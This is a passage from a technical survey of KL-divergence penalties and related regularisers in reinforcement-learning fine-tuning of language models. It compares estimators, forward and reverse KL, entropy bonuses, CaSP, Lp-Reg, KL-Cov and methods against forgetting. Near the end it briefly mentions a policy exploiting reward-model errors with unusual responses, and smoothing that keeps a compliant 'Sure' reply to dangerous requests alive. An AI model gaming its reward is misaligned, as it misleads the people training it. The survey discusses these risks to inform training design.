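| Moving reference, top-k reverse KL | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| Same, plus a push towards the tail | 45.6 | 42.5 |
| Moving reference, top-k forward KL | 45.8 | 42.3 |

With k3 in the loss, the expected gradient at each prefix is already that of the forward KL. The step from 34.8% to 42.3% therefore includes more of the vocabulary in the calculation without changing the direction of the KL. This is the clearest evidence that sampling noise was limiting the penalty's effect.

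Computing the reverse KL accurately raised the average only to 36.4%. The larger gain came when Zhang and Ba added `delta` to the loss as a regulariser to move probability from the top tokens to the tail. The same addition made almost no difference with the forward KL. The policy also kept a higher entropy with the forward KL than with the plain reverse KL during most of training. For this task, keeping alternative tokens available seems to have mattered at least as much as removing noise from the penalty.

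Further runs suggest that the exact treatment of the tail hardly affected accuracy. Larger values of k helped slightly. At k = 32, dropping the tail from the forward KL gave an average accuracy of 42.2%, against 42.3% for the complete estimate. For the reverse KL with the added regulariser, when the response's own token fell in the tail, using it instead of drawing another gave 41.6%.

Zhang and Ba attribute the small difference to a trade-off between bias and variance. In a synthetic test, dropping the tail instead of including it reduced the gradient error with few samples but increased it with many. They recommend sampling the tail when k is small and consider dropping it when k is large. But accuracy on factual questions is a poor test of the tail because, as the forward-KL calculation above shows, dropping the tail can favour eliminating rare tokens even while the most likely answers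 stay good.

A logit-level KL also does not have to keep a policy near its starting point. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) truncates its KL to 100 tokens but sets the penalty against the original model to zero. Its KL compares the policy with a copy given additional information, such as a successful solution. It pulls the two together at 30% of positions and pushes them apart at the rest.

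### A reference model that moves

The moving reference in EMA-PG is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters:

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and η sets how slowly the reference model follows the policy. Zhang and Ba recommend η = 0.99 with an update every ten training steps. If the policy stopped changing, the reference model would close half the gap between them in about 690 steps. The method needs no extra copy of the model, since ordinary training already stores the reference parameters.

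In the search experiment, the moving reference alone raised the average from 31.2% to 34.8%. It also did better than a fixed reference when both used a top-k KL with k = 32. On six mathematics tests with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, EMA-PG averaged 52.8%, compared with 50.3% for GRPO. Zhang and Ba discuss this gain as an effect of the moving reference. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts also rose, so the model did not lose alternative solutions as its average improved.

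Their equations also show what a moving reference gives up. Suppose the reward pushes the parameters in one direction with a constant gradient g. Let α be the learning rate and λ the curvature of the KL in that direction, which measures how fast the penalty grows. With a fixed reference model, the policy stops at a distance of g/(βλ), where the reward and the penalty balance. With a reference updated at every step, the distance between the two models settles at

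αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

but both keep moving. Substituting this distance into the policy's update gives a speed of (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ) times the speed without a penalty. If η is 0.99 and αβλ is 0.01, the policy keeps moving at half speed for as long as the reward pushes it.

The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it ends up from the supervised model. This may suit RLVR, where the reward is reliable and the aim is to learn new behaviour. It works poorly for keeping rare tokens near their original probabilities, because the reference model absorbs slow drift and the penalty then pulls the policy toward the new probabilities. The curvature is also small for changes that affect only rare tokens, so the moving reference slows those changes least.

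The penalty also can't be too strong. Zhang and Ba find that the distance between the models converges only if αβλ stays below 1 + η in the direction of greatest curvature. If αβλ is between η and 1 + η, the distance oscillates as it converges. The analysis assumes that the gradient and the curvature change very slowly, so these bounds are only a guide in real training.

### Replacing PPO's clipping

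PPO and GRPO limit the importance weight π/π_old, usually by clipping it, but this limit also applies to only one token per prefix. Zhang proposes KLPO, which replaces the weight with a KL divergence.

KLPO starts from the policy that maximises the advantage minus β times its KL from the older policy μ. At each prefix c, this policy satisfies

β log [π*(v|c)/μ(v|c)] = A(v, c) − C(c)

where A is the advantage of token v and C depends only on the prefix. KLPO fits this equation by least squares on the older policy's responses. The log-ratio becomes one side of a regression instead of a multiplier that can explode, so there is nothing to clip. Minimising over the unknown C turns it into β KL(μ, π) at that prefix, a quantity that includes the unsampled tokens.

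Computing this KL requires the older policy's next-token probabilities, which a training system with many separate machines must record during generation. Zhang compares four options:

| Method | Additional records per generated token | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Full sum | The whole distribution | Exact at visited prefixes |
| M additional samples | M tokens and their log-probabilities | Correct on average |
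| Top k with merged tail | k tokens and their probabilities | Biased unless the tail is one token |
| Binary | None | Biased |

The additional samples must be independent of the response. If the program reused the response's token for the correction, the two log-probabilities in the update would cancel and leave no gradient.

In exact KLPO, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Merging the tail biases the correction, making it too small by the KL inside the tail, so the constant can change the update. Training may then no longer stop at the intended policy.

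Zhang leaves large-scale tests of KLPO to future work, so it is unclear how much these errors matter. A related method, BPO, already uses the binary KL, but according to Zhang its practical version still includes clipping. The divergence in both methods limits how far the policy moves from recent policies. It cannot replace a penalty against the supervised model, because many small permitted steps can add up to a large change.

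### What remains after an exact sum

Summing over the vocabulary pulls on a rare token regularly but still weakly, because the reverse-KL gradient still contains the factor p_v. The estimate that undoing one negative update takes 80 visits used an exact sum, as did the experiments in which Strauss and colleagues observed slow learning.

An exact sum also has no direct effect at prefixes that training never visits, and neither does drawing additional tail tokens. If the policy answers "Name a fruit" with "Apple" and the program draws "Pear" as an additional tail token, it scores "Pear" but continues from "Apple", so it doesn't compute the penalty on the tokens that could follow "Pear".

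## Objectives that keep probability on alternative tokens

Training can keep rare tokens from disappearing by changing the objective instead of computing the reverse KL more accurately. Options include using the forward KL, penalising logits directly, rewarding entropy, and protecting selected tokens from updates that would suppress them. Most of these methods have been tested in RLVR, so their relevance to preference training depends on which parts of each method need a reliable answer checker.

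### The forward KL gradient

At one prefix, again write p for the policy's probabilities and q for the reference model's. In the forward KL,

KL(q, p) = Σ_u q_u log(q_u/p_u)

only the log p_u terms depend on the policy. Raising z_v changes log p_u by 1[u = v] − p_v, so

∂KL(q, p)/∂z_v = −Σ_u q_u (1[u = v] − p_v) = p_v − q_v

As p_v goes to zero, this gradient approaches −q_v instead of fading. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.10, and the policy lowers it and scales up the others in proportion:

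| Policy's probability for the token | Reverse-KL gradient | Forward-KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.035 | −0.050 |
| 0.01 | −0.024 | −0.090 |
| 0.001 | −0.005 | −0.099 |
| 0.000001 | −0.00001 | −0.100 |

When the token's probability is 0.001, the forward KL pulls it up about 21 times as hard as the reverse KL does, but this advantage shrinks as the probability recovers. With only two options and freely adjustable logits, raising the probability from 0.001 back to 0.05 takes about six times as many small steps under the reverse KL as under the forward KL.

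The forward KL to the reference is no harder to calculate than the reverse KL, because the reference network returns all its logits at every visited prefix. Using k3 in the loss gives the same gradient on average, but an exact sum over the vocabulary gives that gradient every time a prefix is visited. A forward KL towards the optimal policy π* is much harder to use. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls it intractable because it needs samples from that policy, and instead approximates it within each group of responses.

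### Behaviour that ought to disappear

The forward KL's constant pull also keeps probability on tokens that training should remove. As a bad token becomes rarer, the reward pushes it down less, while the forward KL keeps pulling it back up. The two balance when p_v is roughly βq_v divided by the reward gap.

Tang and Munos give the exact optimum for whole responses:

π(y|x) = β π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x, y))

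where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With the reverse KL, a response's probability falls exponentially as its reward gap grows relative to β. Here it falls only in inverse proportion. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer 30% of the time and a good one 70%, with rewards of 0 and 1. The optimal policies give the bad answer with these probabilities:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
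| 1 | 14% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.002% | 2.8% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.3% |

To reduce the bad answer's probability to one in a million with the forward KL, β would have to be about 0.000003. A β that small would do little to keep probability on good alternatives whose rewards are only slightly lower than the best.

Under either KL, two responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, because they have the same denominator. The forward KL therefore doesn't make a rare correct solution more common relative to another correct one. It mainly keeps probability on responses with lower rewards.

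It doesn't always preserve even those. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups responses by strategy and shows that the best strategy reaches a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever its reward lead is at least β(1 − ν)/ε, where ν is the strategy's probability under the reference model. If ν is 0.2, a lead of 16β is enough for 95%. With β at 0.001, a strategy would reach that level by succeeding 1.6 percentage points more often than the others. Under the reverse KL, a lead of about 4.3β would be enough.

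Experiments on the direction of the KL have given mixed results. In RLVR, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that the reverse KL produced a single style of solution, while the forward KL produced several and improved success on both single and repeated attempts. The forward KL also beat the plain reverse KL in Zhang and Ba's search experiments. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint, also helped, even though its gradient contains the factor p_v and is only −0.002 for the token at 0.001, weaker than the reverse KL's. A stronger pull on rare tokens is therefore probably not the only reason for these gains.

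*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It compares two versions of PPO that differ in the direction of the KL between the current policy and the one that generated the samples. The forward version learned more steadily but consistently ended with lower performance. The paper suggests that the forward KL made the policy too conservative. Because this KL uses a recent policy instead of the supervised model, the result is only indirect evidence about the usual reference penalty.

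### Squared differences between logits

A penalty on the logits themselves also avoids the factor p_v. Let d_v be the policy's logit for token v minus the reference model's, and d̄ the plain average of these differences over the vocabulary. Subtracting d̄ removes any constant added to all the logits, which would not affect the probabilities. The penalty

½ Σ_v (d_v − d̄)²

has the gradient d_v − d̄, which equals the token's log-ratio minus the plain average of all log-ratios. For the token that fell from 0.10 to 0.001, the gradient is about −4.7 with a large vocabulary.

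The penalty for a given proportional change is the same whatever the token's probability. A fall from 10^−12 to 10^−13 is penalised as much as one from 0.1 to 0.01, although no user would notice the first. If 50,000 irrelevant logits each moved by 0.1, half of them up and half down, the penalty would be 250, compared with 11 for cutting one plausible token's probability a hundredfold, as above. Almost any change to the network's hidden state moves thousands of irrelevant logits, so the penalty could obstruct useful learning just to preserve distinctions among tokens that never appear.

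The penalty can also push a token in the wrong direction. In the five-token example, token 3 has a log-ratio of −0.41, so it is already below its reference probability. The penalty still lowers its logit further, because −0.41 is above the average log-ratio of −0.53.

Weighting the squares solves part of this problem. If the weights are the policy's probabilities, the factor p_v reappears in the gradient, as it does for k2 in the loss. If the weights are the reference model's probabilities, and d̄ uses the same weights, the gradient for the token at 0.001 is −0.42, about four times the forward KL's gradient, and irrelevant tokens add almost nothing to the loss.

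SquaredPO provides some evidence from offline preference training, where it reduced likelihood displacement. It uses the same weighting by the reference model, but squares the log-ratios of whole responses. Those results don't show how squared logit differences over a whole vocabulary would affect a policy trained on preferences.

### Rewarding entropy

An entropy bonus adds αH to the objective, where H is the entropy of the token distribution p and α sets the strength. The reverse KL from p to a uniform distribution over V tokens is log V − H, so the bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, which contains no information about which tokens make sense.

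The gradient shows the same flaw. In the form that Chen and colleagues derive for RLVR, raising z_v changes the entropy by

−p_v (log p_v + H)

The bonus changes a token's logit by an amount that depends on the token's probability but not on its identity. In the five-token example, it raises the logit of token 5 by 0.035α per unit of learning rate, whether the token is "wait" or a random piece of a web address. The change contains the factor p_v, so it is small for any one very rare token.

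Small pushes can still add up over a large vocabulary. If the objective includes both an entropy bonus and a reverse-KL penalty, and all tokens have equal value, the optimal probabilities are proportional to

q_v^(β/(α+β))

The exponent is below 1, which flattens the reference distribution just as a higher sampling temperature does. Suppose five plausible tokens share 99.9% of the reference probability and 100,000 implausible ones share the remaining 0.1%. If α is a ninth of β, the implausible tokens' share rises to 0.5%. If α equals β, it rises to 82%. A reward that gives low scores to implausible tokens would reduce these shares, but the bonus would still push them up.

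In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that, on mathematics problems, an entropy bonus made models sample low-probability, out-of-place words such as "cost" and "fine" more often. The bonus lowered average accuracy from 57.4% to 50.4% for Qwen3-14B-Base and from 48.6% to 23.3% for Qwen2.5-32B-Base. They used only one coefficient, 0.002, so a smaller bonus might have done less damage.

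Adjusting the entropy bonus during training limits how much randomness it adds. One method in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) changes the bonus's coefficient to keep entropy above about 0.37, its level before training. But a policy can meet that target by spreading probability over the wrong tokens.

Entropy is also an unreliable measure of what a policy can still do. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in RLVR, yet the 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of a set of competition problems. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that output diversity collapses in RLHF for flow-based generators, which turn noise into outputs step by step, even though the noise schedule fixes their policy entropy.

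*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proposes maximising entropy in RLHF subject to a constraint on quality. If that constraint were only a minimum average reward, the optimal policy would be proportional to exp(λr), with no reference model in the formula. Responses with equal rewards would be equally likely, and only the reward model would separate fluent text from nonsense. This would be a risky substitute for a reference penalty, because reward models are least reliable on text unlike their training data.

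### CaSP: spreading updates over the top tokens

Peng and colleagues' method, CaSP, avoids this problem by spreading probability only over the policy's top N tokens. It changes both positive and negative updates, but only at positions where the policy's entropy is high compared with the rest of the response.

An ordinary positive update moves the logits along e_u − p, where u is the sampled token. CaSP replaces e_u with

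(1 − α) e_u + (α/N) Σ_(v in top N) e_v

so α is now the share of the update that the top tokens divide equally. Suppose the program rewards token 1 in the five-token example, with α at 0.1 and N at 3:

| Token | Probability | Ordinary change in logit | Change with CaSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | +0.400 | +0.333 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.250 | −0.217 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.100 | −0.067 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
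| 5 | 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

If the program kept rewarding token 1, ordinary updates would drive that token's probability towards 1. CaSP would stop it at about 0.933, leaving 0.033 each for tokens 2 and 3, while the probabilities of tokens 4 and 5 would still fall towards 0. In practice, tokens 2 and 3 could fall below 0.033, because a position leaves the high-entropy group as the policy becomes more confident there.

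CaSP's positive update is closely related to the forward KL. If U is the uniform distribution over the top N tokens, the update equals

(1 − α)(e_u − p) + α(U − p)

and U − p is the descent direction for KL(U, p). CaSP therefore adds a forward-KL pull towards equal probabilities for the top tokens. It doesn't restore their proportions under the reference model, so it can itself cause drift among equally good tokens.

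To counter the squeezing effect, CaSP multiplies a negative update by a factor above 1 if the sampled token is the most probable one, and leaves other negative updates unchanged. This offsets squeezing but doesn't stop those other updates from causing it.

Peng and colleagues first tested CaSP on a small tree, where a response consists of three choices from A, B, C and D, and six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. GRPO collapsed onto one of the six. With an entropy bonus, the policy found all six, but only 48% of its responses were correct because it also spread probability over sequences that earn no reward. CaSP kept all six, and 100% of its responses were correct.

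After the first choice, only one continuation can lead to a reward, so smoothing over several tokens there would encourage errors. This is probably why limiting CaSP to uncertain positions matters. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, applying CaSP at every position lowered single-attempt accuracy by 9.3%.

These are averages over six mathematics tests for the same model, in per cent:

| Training | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 |
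|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 76.4 |
| GRPO | 41.7 | 76.1 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 39.8 | 78.1 |
| Incorrect responses only | 39.5 | 80.3 |
| KL-Cov | 42.5 | 79.0 |
| CaSP | 43.4 | 80.5 |

Training only on incorrect responses almost matched CaSP over 256 attempts but did worse on single attempts. For Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO reduced success over 128 attempts from 75.9% to 71.6%, while CaSP ended at 76.5%. CaSP also did better on single attempts, with 49.0% success compared with 46.5% for GRPO. The gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at 0.7 points on one attempt and 1.3 points on 256.

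CaSP also helped outside mathematics. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, its single-attempt accuracy was close to GRPO's (34.6% against 34.0%), but it raised success over 128 attempts from 48.6% to 55.1%. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, it raised average accuracy from 33.9% to 36.0%.

The results don't depend on a large N, since performance first rose and then fell as Peng and colleagues increased it from 1 to 5. Increasing α kept improving success over 256 attempts up to 0.1, the highest value they tried, but single-attempt accuracy was best at 0.01. CaSP protects a few leading alternatives rather than the tail of the distribution, and they acknowledge that it can't recover a useful token that has already dropped out of the top N.

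### Lp-Reg and KL-Cov: protecting selected tokens

Huang and colleagues found that GRPO suppressed low-probability uses of words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, these words were consistently more probable on average than irrelevant ones. Their method, Lp-Reg, uses this difference to decide which low-probability tokens to protect.

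At each prefix, Lp-Reg builds a proxy distribution, m, by discarding tokens whose probability is at most 2% of the top token's and scaling up the rest to sum to one. In the five-token example, the threshold is 0.012, so token 5 counts as noise and the probabilities of the others grow by about 1%. The method adds the penalty KL(m, p) only if the sampled token has a negative advantage, was not discarded, and is among the least probable 0.5% or 1% of sampled tokens in the batch.

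The results below are average accuracies on five mathematics tests, in per cent, using each method's best score during training. The middle column indicates whether the program made one update per batch of fresh samples or eight:

| Training | Updates per batch | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen2.5-32B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 57.4 | 48.6 |
| Lp-Reg | 1 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | 8 | 51.1 | 47.3 |
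| KL-Cov | 8 | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| Lp-Reg | 8 | 57.1 | 50.6 |

Lp-Reg did best with one update per batch, and the larger model trained stably for 3,000 steps. With eight updates, it performed about as well as KL-Cov. Removing the noise filter made entropy explode and performance collapse, which is further evidence against protecting every rare token. Forward KL worked much better than reverse KL in this method.

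It is less clear why Lp-Reg works. Huang and colleagues point out that the forward KL becomes large when a protected token's probability approaches zero. But with one update per batch, the proxy comes from the current policy, so the two distributions are almost the same. Suppose the program samples token 4 with an advantage of −1. The ordinary update lowers its logit by 0.96, while the exact gradient of the penalty raises it by only 0.0004. The penalty has a larger effect on token 5, lowering its logit by 0.01 because the token counts as noise.

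With several updates per batch, the proxy stays fixed and the protection grows. If token 4's probability fell to 0.001 before the next update, the penalty would raise its logit by 0.039. A program that estimated the KL from the sampled token alone could protect token 4 more strongly, and could almost cancel an update with an advantage of −1. The gain with one update per batch may therefore depend on the implementation, or come more from suppressing noise than from protecting useful tokens.

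KL-Cov selects tokens with a high covariance between log-probability and advantage. These are either likely tokens with a high advantage or unlikely tokens with a low one, and updates on both usually concentrate the distribution, which lowers its entropy. In the settings that *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) lists, the method selects 0.02% of tokens and penalises KL(π_old, π) on them with a weight of 1.

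Since π_old is the policy that generated the samples, this penalty has no gradient on the first update from a batch. On later updates it slows changes at the selected positions, but each batch has a new π_old, and nothing pulls the policy back to the supervised model.

KL-Cov's developers report in verl's *Recipe* (2025) that average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was higher with KL-Cov than with GRPO: 40.6% versus 38.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 52.2% versus 45.8% for Qwen2.5-32B. When GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high.

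In a later comparison, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* also ranked KL-Cov first across five tests for 7-billion-parameter models, at 35.7%. Clip-Cov, a variant that blocks updates on selected high-covariance tokens instead of penalising them, had the highest average at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, its accuracy on one test fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. By then, most updates contained neither a useful reward signal nor any token for Clip-Cov to act on, so it could do little to help the policy recover.

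### From checked answers to learned rewards

These parts of the argument apply directly to RLHF, because the softmax works the same way whatever produces the reward. The forward KL still pushes up the probability of nearly eliminated tokens, negative updates on unlikely tokens still tend to shift probability to the most likely token, and an entropy bonus still doesn't distinguish sensible tokens from nonsensical ones.

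The selection rules are less certain to carry over. Lp-Reg and CaSP treat a token's probability under the policy as a sign of its usefulness. That is reasonable when the alternatives are "wait" and "cost" in a mathematical argument, but "Sure" may be a plausible first word in reply to a dangerous request, and the filter would keep it.

Suppose the policy begins such a reply with a refusal 97% of the time and with "Sure" 3% of the time. With α at 0.1 and N at 3, CaSP's target for "Sure" after a rewarded refusal is 3.3%. If the position counts as uncertain, rewarding the refusal slightly raises the logit of "Sure". Negative updates would counteract this when the policy samples "Sure" and the reward model gives the reply a low score, but the smoothing would still make "Sure" harder to eliminate.

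Graded rewards also change what a negative update means. In RLVR, it usually means the answer was wrong, and updates stop when every response in the group is correct. If a reward model instead gives four acceptable responses scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, two are below average and receive negative advantages. CaSP would then penalise their top tokens more strongly, even though the responses are acceptable, and would keep doing so as long as the scores differed.

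More exploration is also less clearly beneficial with a learned reward, because a reward model may give a high score to an unusual response that exploits one of its errors. A reliable checker rewards an unusual solution only if it reaches the right answer. Lp-Reg, CaSP and KL-Cov don't limit the total distance from the supervised model, so in RLHF they would need a separate reference penalty. A forward KL towards the supervised model helps keep the trained model close to it, but preserves its undesirable behaviour along with its good alternatives.

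Success is also measured differently. A model given 256 attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds if one answer is correct, even if the other 255 are wrong. An assistant's users see the responses it samples, so if training preserves a harmful alternative response to a prompt at a probability of 1%, about one in a hundred users who send that prompt will receive it.

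## Limiting drift on prompts and prefixes that training never visits

Exact sums, forward KLs and smoothing rules work only at prefixes that the networks process during training. Users send a deployed model many other prompts, and training can change its probabilities on those prompts a great deal without affecting the penalty.

### Why the usual penalty does not reach them

The sequence-level KL gives zero weight to any prompt outside the training set, no matter how many tokens or responses the estimate includes. The penalty affects the model's distributions on those prompts only through the shared parameters.

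That link can be weak. For small changes, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, approximate the KL on a set of prompts by

KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

For a small parameter change Δ, the KL on a set of prompts is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the token probabilities on those prompts. Suppose a model has two parameters and F is diagonal, with entries of 1 and 0.01 on the training prompts but 0.01 and 1 on all others. If training changes the first parameter by 0.1 and the second by 1, the KL is about 0.01 on the training prompts and 0.50 on the others. A penalty computed on the other prompts would pull the second parameter back a hundred times as hard as one computed on the training prompts.

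Luo and colleagues also prove that the KL on the other prompts limits how much performance there can change:

|change in average reward| ≤ B √(KL/2)

Here the KL is the sequence-level forward KL from the old policy to the new one, and B is the largest difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. For answers scored 0 or 1, a KL of 0.02 nats guarantees that accuracy changes by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound no longer rules out any change in accuracy, and an average of only 0.002 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 1,000-token response. The bound is therefore more useful for choosing what to measure than for predicting how much performance will drop.

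### Measuring drift away from the training prompts

The most direct way to measure this drift is to sample answers from the reference model on prompts unlike the training set, then compute the full-vocabulary KL between the policy and the reference model at every prefix. These answers include continuations that the policy has stopped producing. A thorough test also needs answers sampled from the policy, because they include continuations that it has started producing since training began.

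Drift can also be measured on pretraining text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) converts the rise in next-token loss on this text into an equivalent reduction in pretraining tokens. A score of 90% means the model predicts the text as well as if it had trained on 10% fewer tokens.

Tests of earlier abilities show more clearly what users would notice. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics lowered models' safety and helpfulness rewards, though less in larger models. The rewards fell further as the KL per token from the original model grew.

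But accuracy can stay the same while probabilities change a lot. If a question has two possible answers and a model raises its probability for the right one from 0.60 to 0.97, its top choice doesn't change, but the forward KL is 0.75. If the model becomes equally confident in its wrong answers, its calibration has worsened. A calibration test groups answers by the model's confidence and checks, for example, whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

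### Training on the policy's own samples

Reinforcement learning often causes little forgetting, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either supervised examples or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier performance, while the supervised models lost much of theirs.

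The forward KL from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. In image classifiers small enough to train many times, a quadratic curve in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, total variation distance 80%, and measures of weight change between 34% and 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%. Lambert quotes the 96% figure without distinguishing between the image classifiers and the language models.

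Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to how it selects among solutions. Suppose the reference model answers "Name a fruit" with "Apple" 45% of the time, "Pear" 10% and "Potato" 45%, and a checker accepts any fruit. Filtering out "Potato" and scaling up the rest gives 82% "Apple" and 18% "Pear", with a reverse KL of 0.60, the lowest of any policy that always succeeds. Training on a supervised dataset that contains only "Pear" would lead to a KL of 2.30. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the successful policy closest to its starting point. One condition is that the family of policies is convex, which is generally not true of neural networks.

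In another of their experiments, on science questions, training only on the policy's own correct answers preserved earlier abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference method that learns from fixed pairs, caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. Negative examples therefore don't explain the protection against forgetting, and DPO on a fixed dataset may lack it too, although DPO's loss, unlike SimPO's, contains a reference model.

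Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar advantage in RLVR with larger models. They trained on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and tested each model on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety datasets. The supervised examples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points:

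| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

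The samples can be slightly stale. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when new answers were generated at the start of each epoch, but it caused substantial forgetting when the correct answers all came from the initial model.

The apparent conflict with the forward KL's ability to preserve alternatives arises because supervised training and a forward-KL penalty measure the divergence from different distributions. Supervised training uses the training data, which may contain little of what the model could do before, whereas the penalty uses the reference model's own distribution. Chen and colleagues used bell curves to compare learning a new target under the forward and reverse KL. When the model was a single curve, it lost slightly less of the old target under the forward KL. When it had separate curves for old and new behaviour, the reverse KL moved the new curve and left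 the old one largely intact.

However, Chen and colleagues found that the relation between the KL on the new task and forgetting did not always hold. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also concludes that the KL between outputs does not fully predict forgetting, and suggests that reinforcement learning helps by preserving more of the model's internal circuits. In the two-parameter example, the KL on the training prompts would predict forgetting well only if training usually changed both parameters together.

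### Runs without a KL penalty

If sampling from the policy already limits drift, the explicit penalty may add little. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero and found similar gains and losses, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, so their results support using the KL to measure drift but don't test whether penalising it limits drift.

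Lambert shows a longer GRPO run with β at zero, which trained the base version of OLMo-2-7B on verifiable rewards for about a million episodes. The reward climbed while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he describes as healthy. The run shows that the KL need not grow without limit when nothing in the objective restrains it. But the policy can still change a lot while its KL from the reference stays level, and the curve doesn't measure drift on prompts outside the run.

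Luo and colleagues found much more forgetting when they trained vision-language models on five recent, unfamiliar tasks in succession. With GRPO and no penalty, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 59.3% on each task immediately after learning it, but 48.5% on the same tasks after training on all five. With a KL penalty on the current task, the averages were 58.7% and 52.2%. The penalty helped this model, but Luo and colleagues report no consistent benefit across three model sizes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports only a modest effect from the standard KL loss.

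These results don't settle the question for RLHF. Its reward model can keep giving higher scores to further changes after the answers are good enough, but five unfamiliar tasks are a harsher test than one round of preference training.

According to Lambert, recent recipes for tool-using agents instead limit how far the model in training drifts from the copy that generates its responses, by skipping updates on tokens where the two differ too much. In one terminal-agent project, instability grew beyond ten assistant turns and was absent below five. Like KLPO, this limit does not replace a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

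### Adding text and prompts to the objective

The oldest remedy brings other text into training. The developers of InstructGPT added

γ E[log π(x)]

to the quantity they maximised, where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight. Lambert reports that they did so to repair losses on public language tests. The term requires access to suitable text and additional computation on every batch.

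A next-token loss on pretraining text also pulls the model towards that text rather than towards the reference model's predictions. Marek and colleagues compared this loss with a KL penalty in supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and tested it on science and general knowledge. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they used data from another model, OLMo 3. Adding the next-token loss on this data increased forgetting, while adding the KL from the original model on the same data almost eliminated it.

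The KL worked equally well on text that Llama had written. Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. The total loss was

L = L_new + λ E[KL(π_ref, π)]

with the KL averaged over the prefixes of these passages. This average weights a prefix by how often the reference model reaches it, so the policy can't avoid the cost by abandoning a branch. If the reference model answers "Pear" 10% of the time, "Pear" and its continuations stay in the penalty even after the policy has stopped giving that answer. The penalty can still miss a branch that the reference model almost never enters.

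For preference training, the extra prompts should also include conversations, since general passages may not cover how an assistant replies to users. The frozen reference model can generate answers to them once, before training starts. After that, each additional token requires a pass through the reference model and a training pass through the policy, but no further generation. HyPO, by contrast, has to sample new responses from the policy throughout training, and it takes its prompts from the preference dataset.

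Replay cannot prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with six million parameters on English text and then taught them Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. In a model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, every gain in Spanish made the English worse, and the weight λ only set the balance between the two languages. Larger models that had reached the same pretraining loss forgot less.

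Developers can also replay examples from earlier training stages. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture that combines some of the original post-training data of the open model Nemotron 3 Super with new responses from the unmodified model. The generated examples can target abilities that the developers particularly want to keep, such as chat and instruction following. Replay is simpler than computing a full-vocabulary KL, but noisier, because it uses only one token at each prefix.

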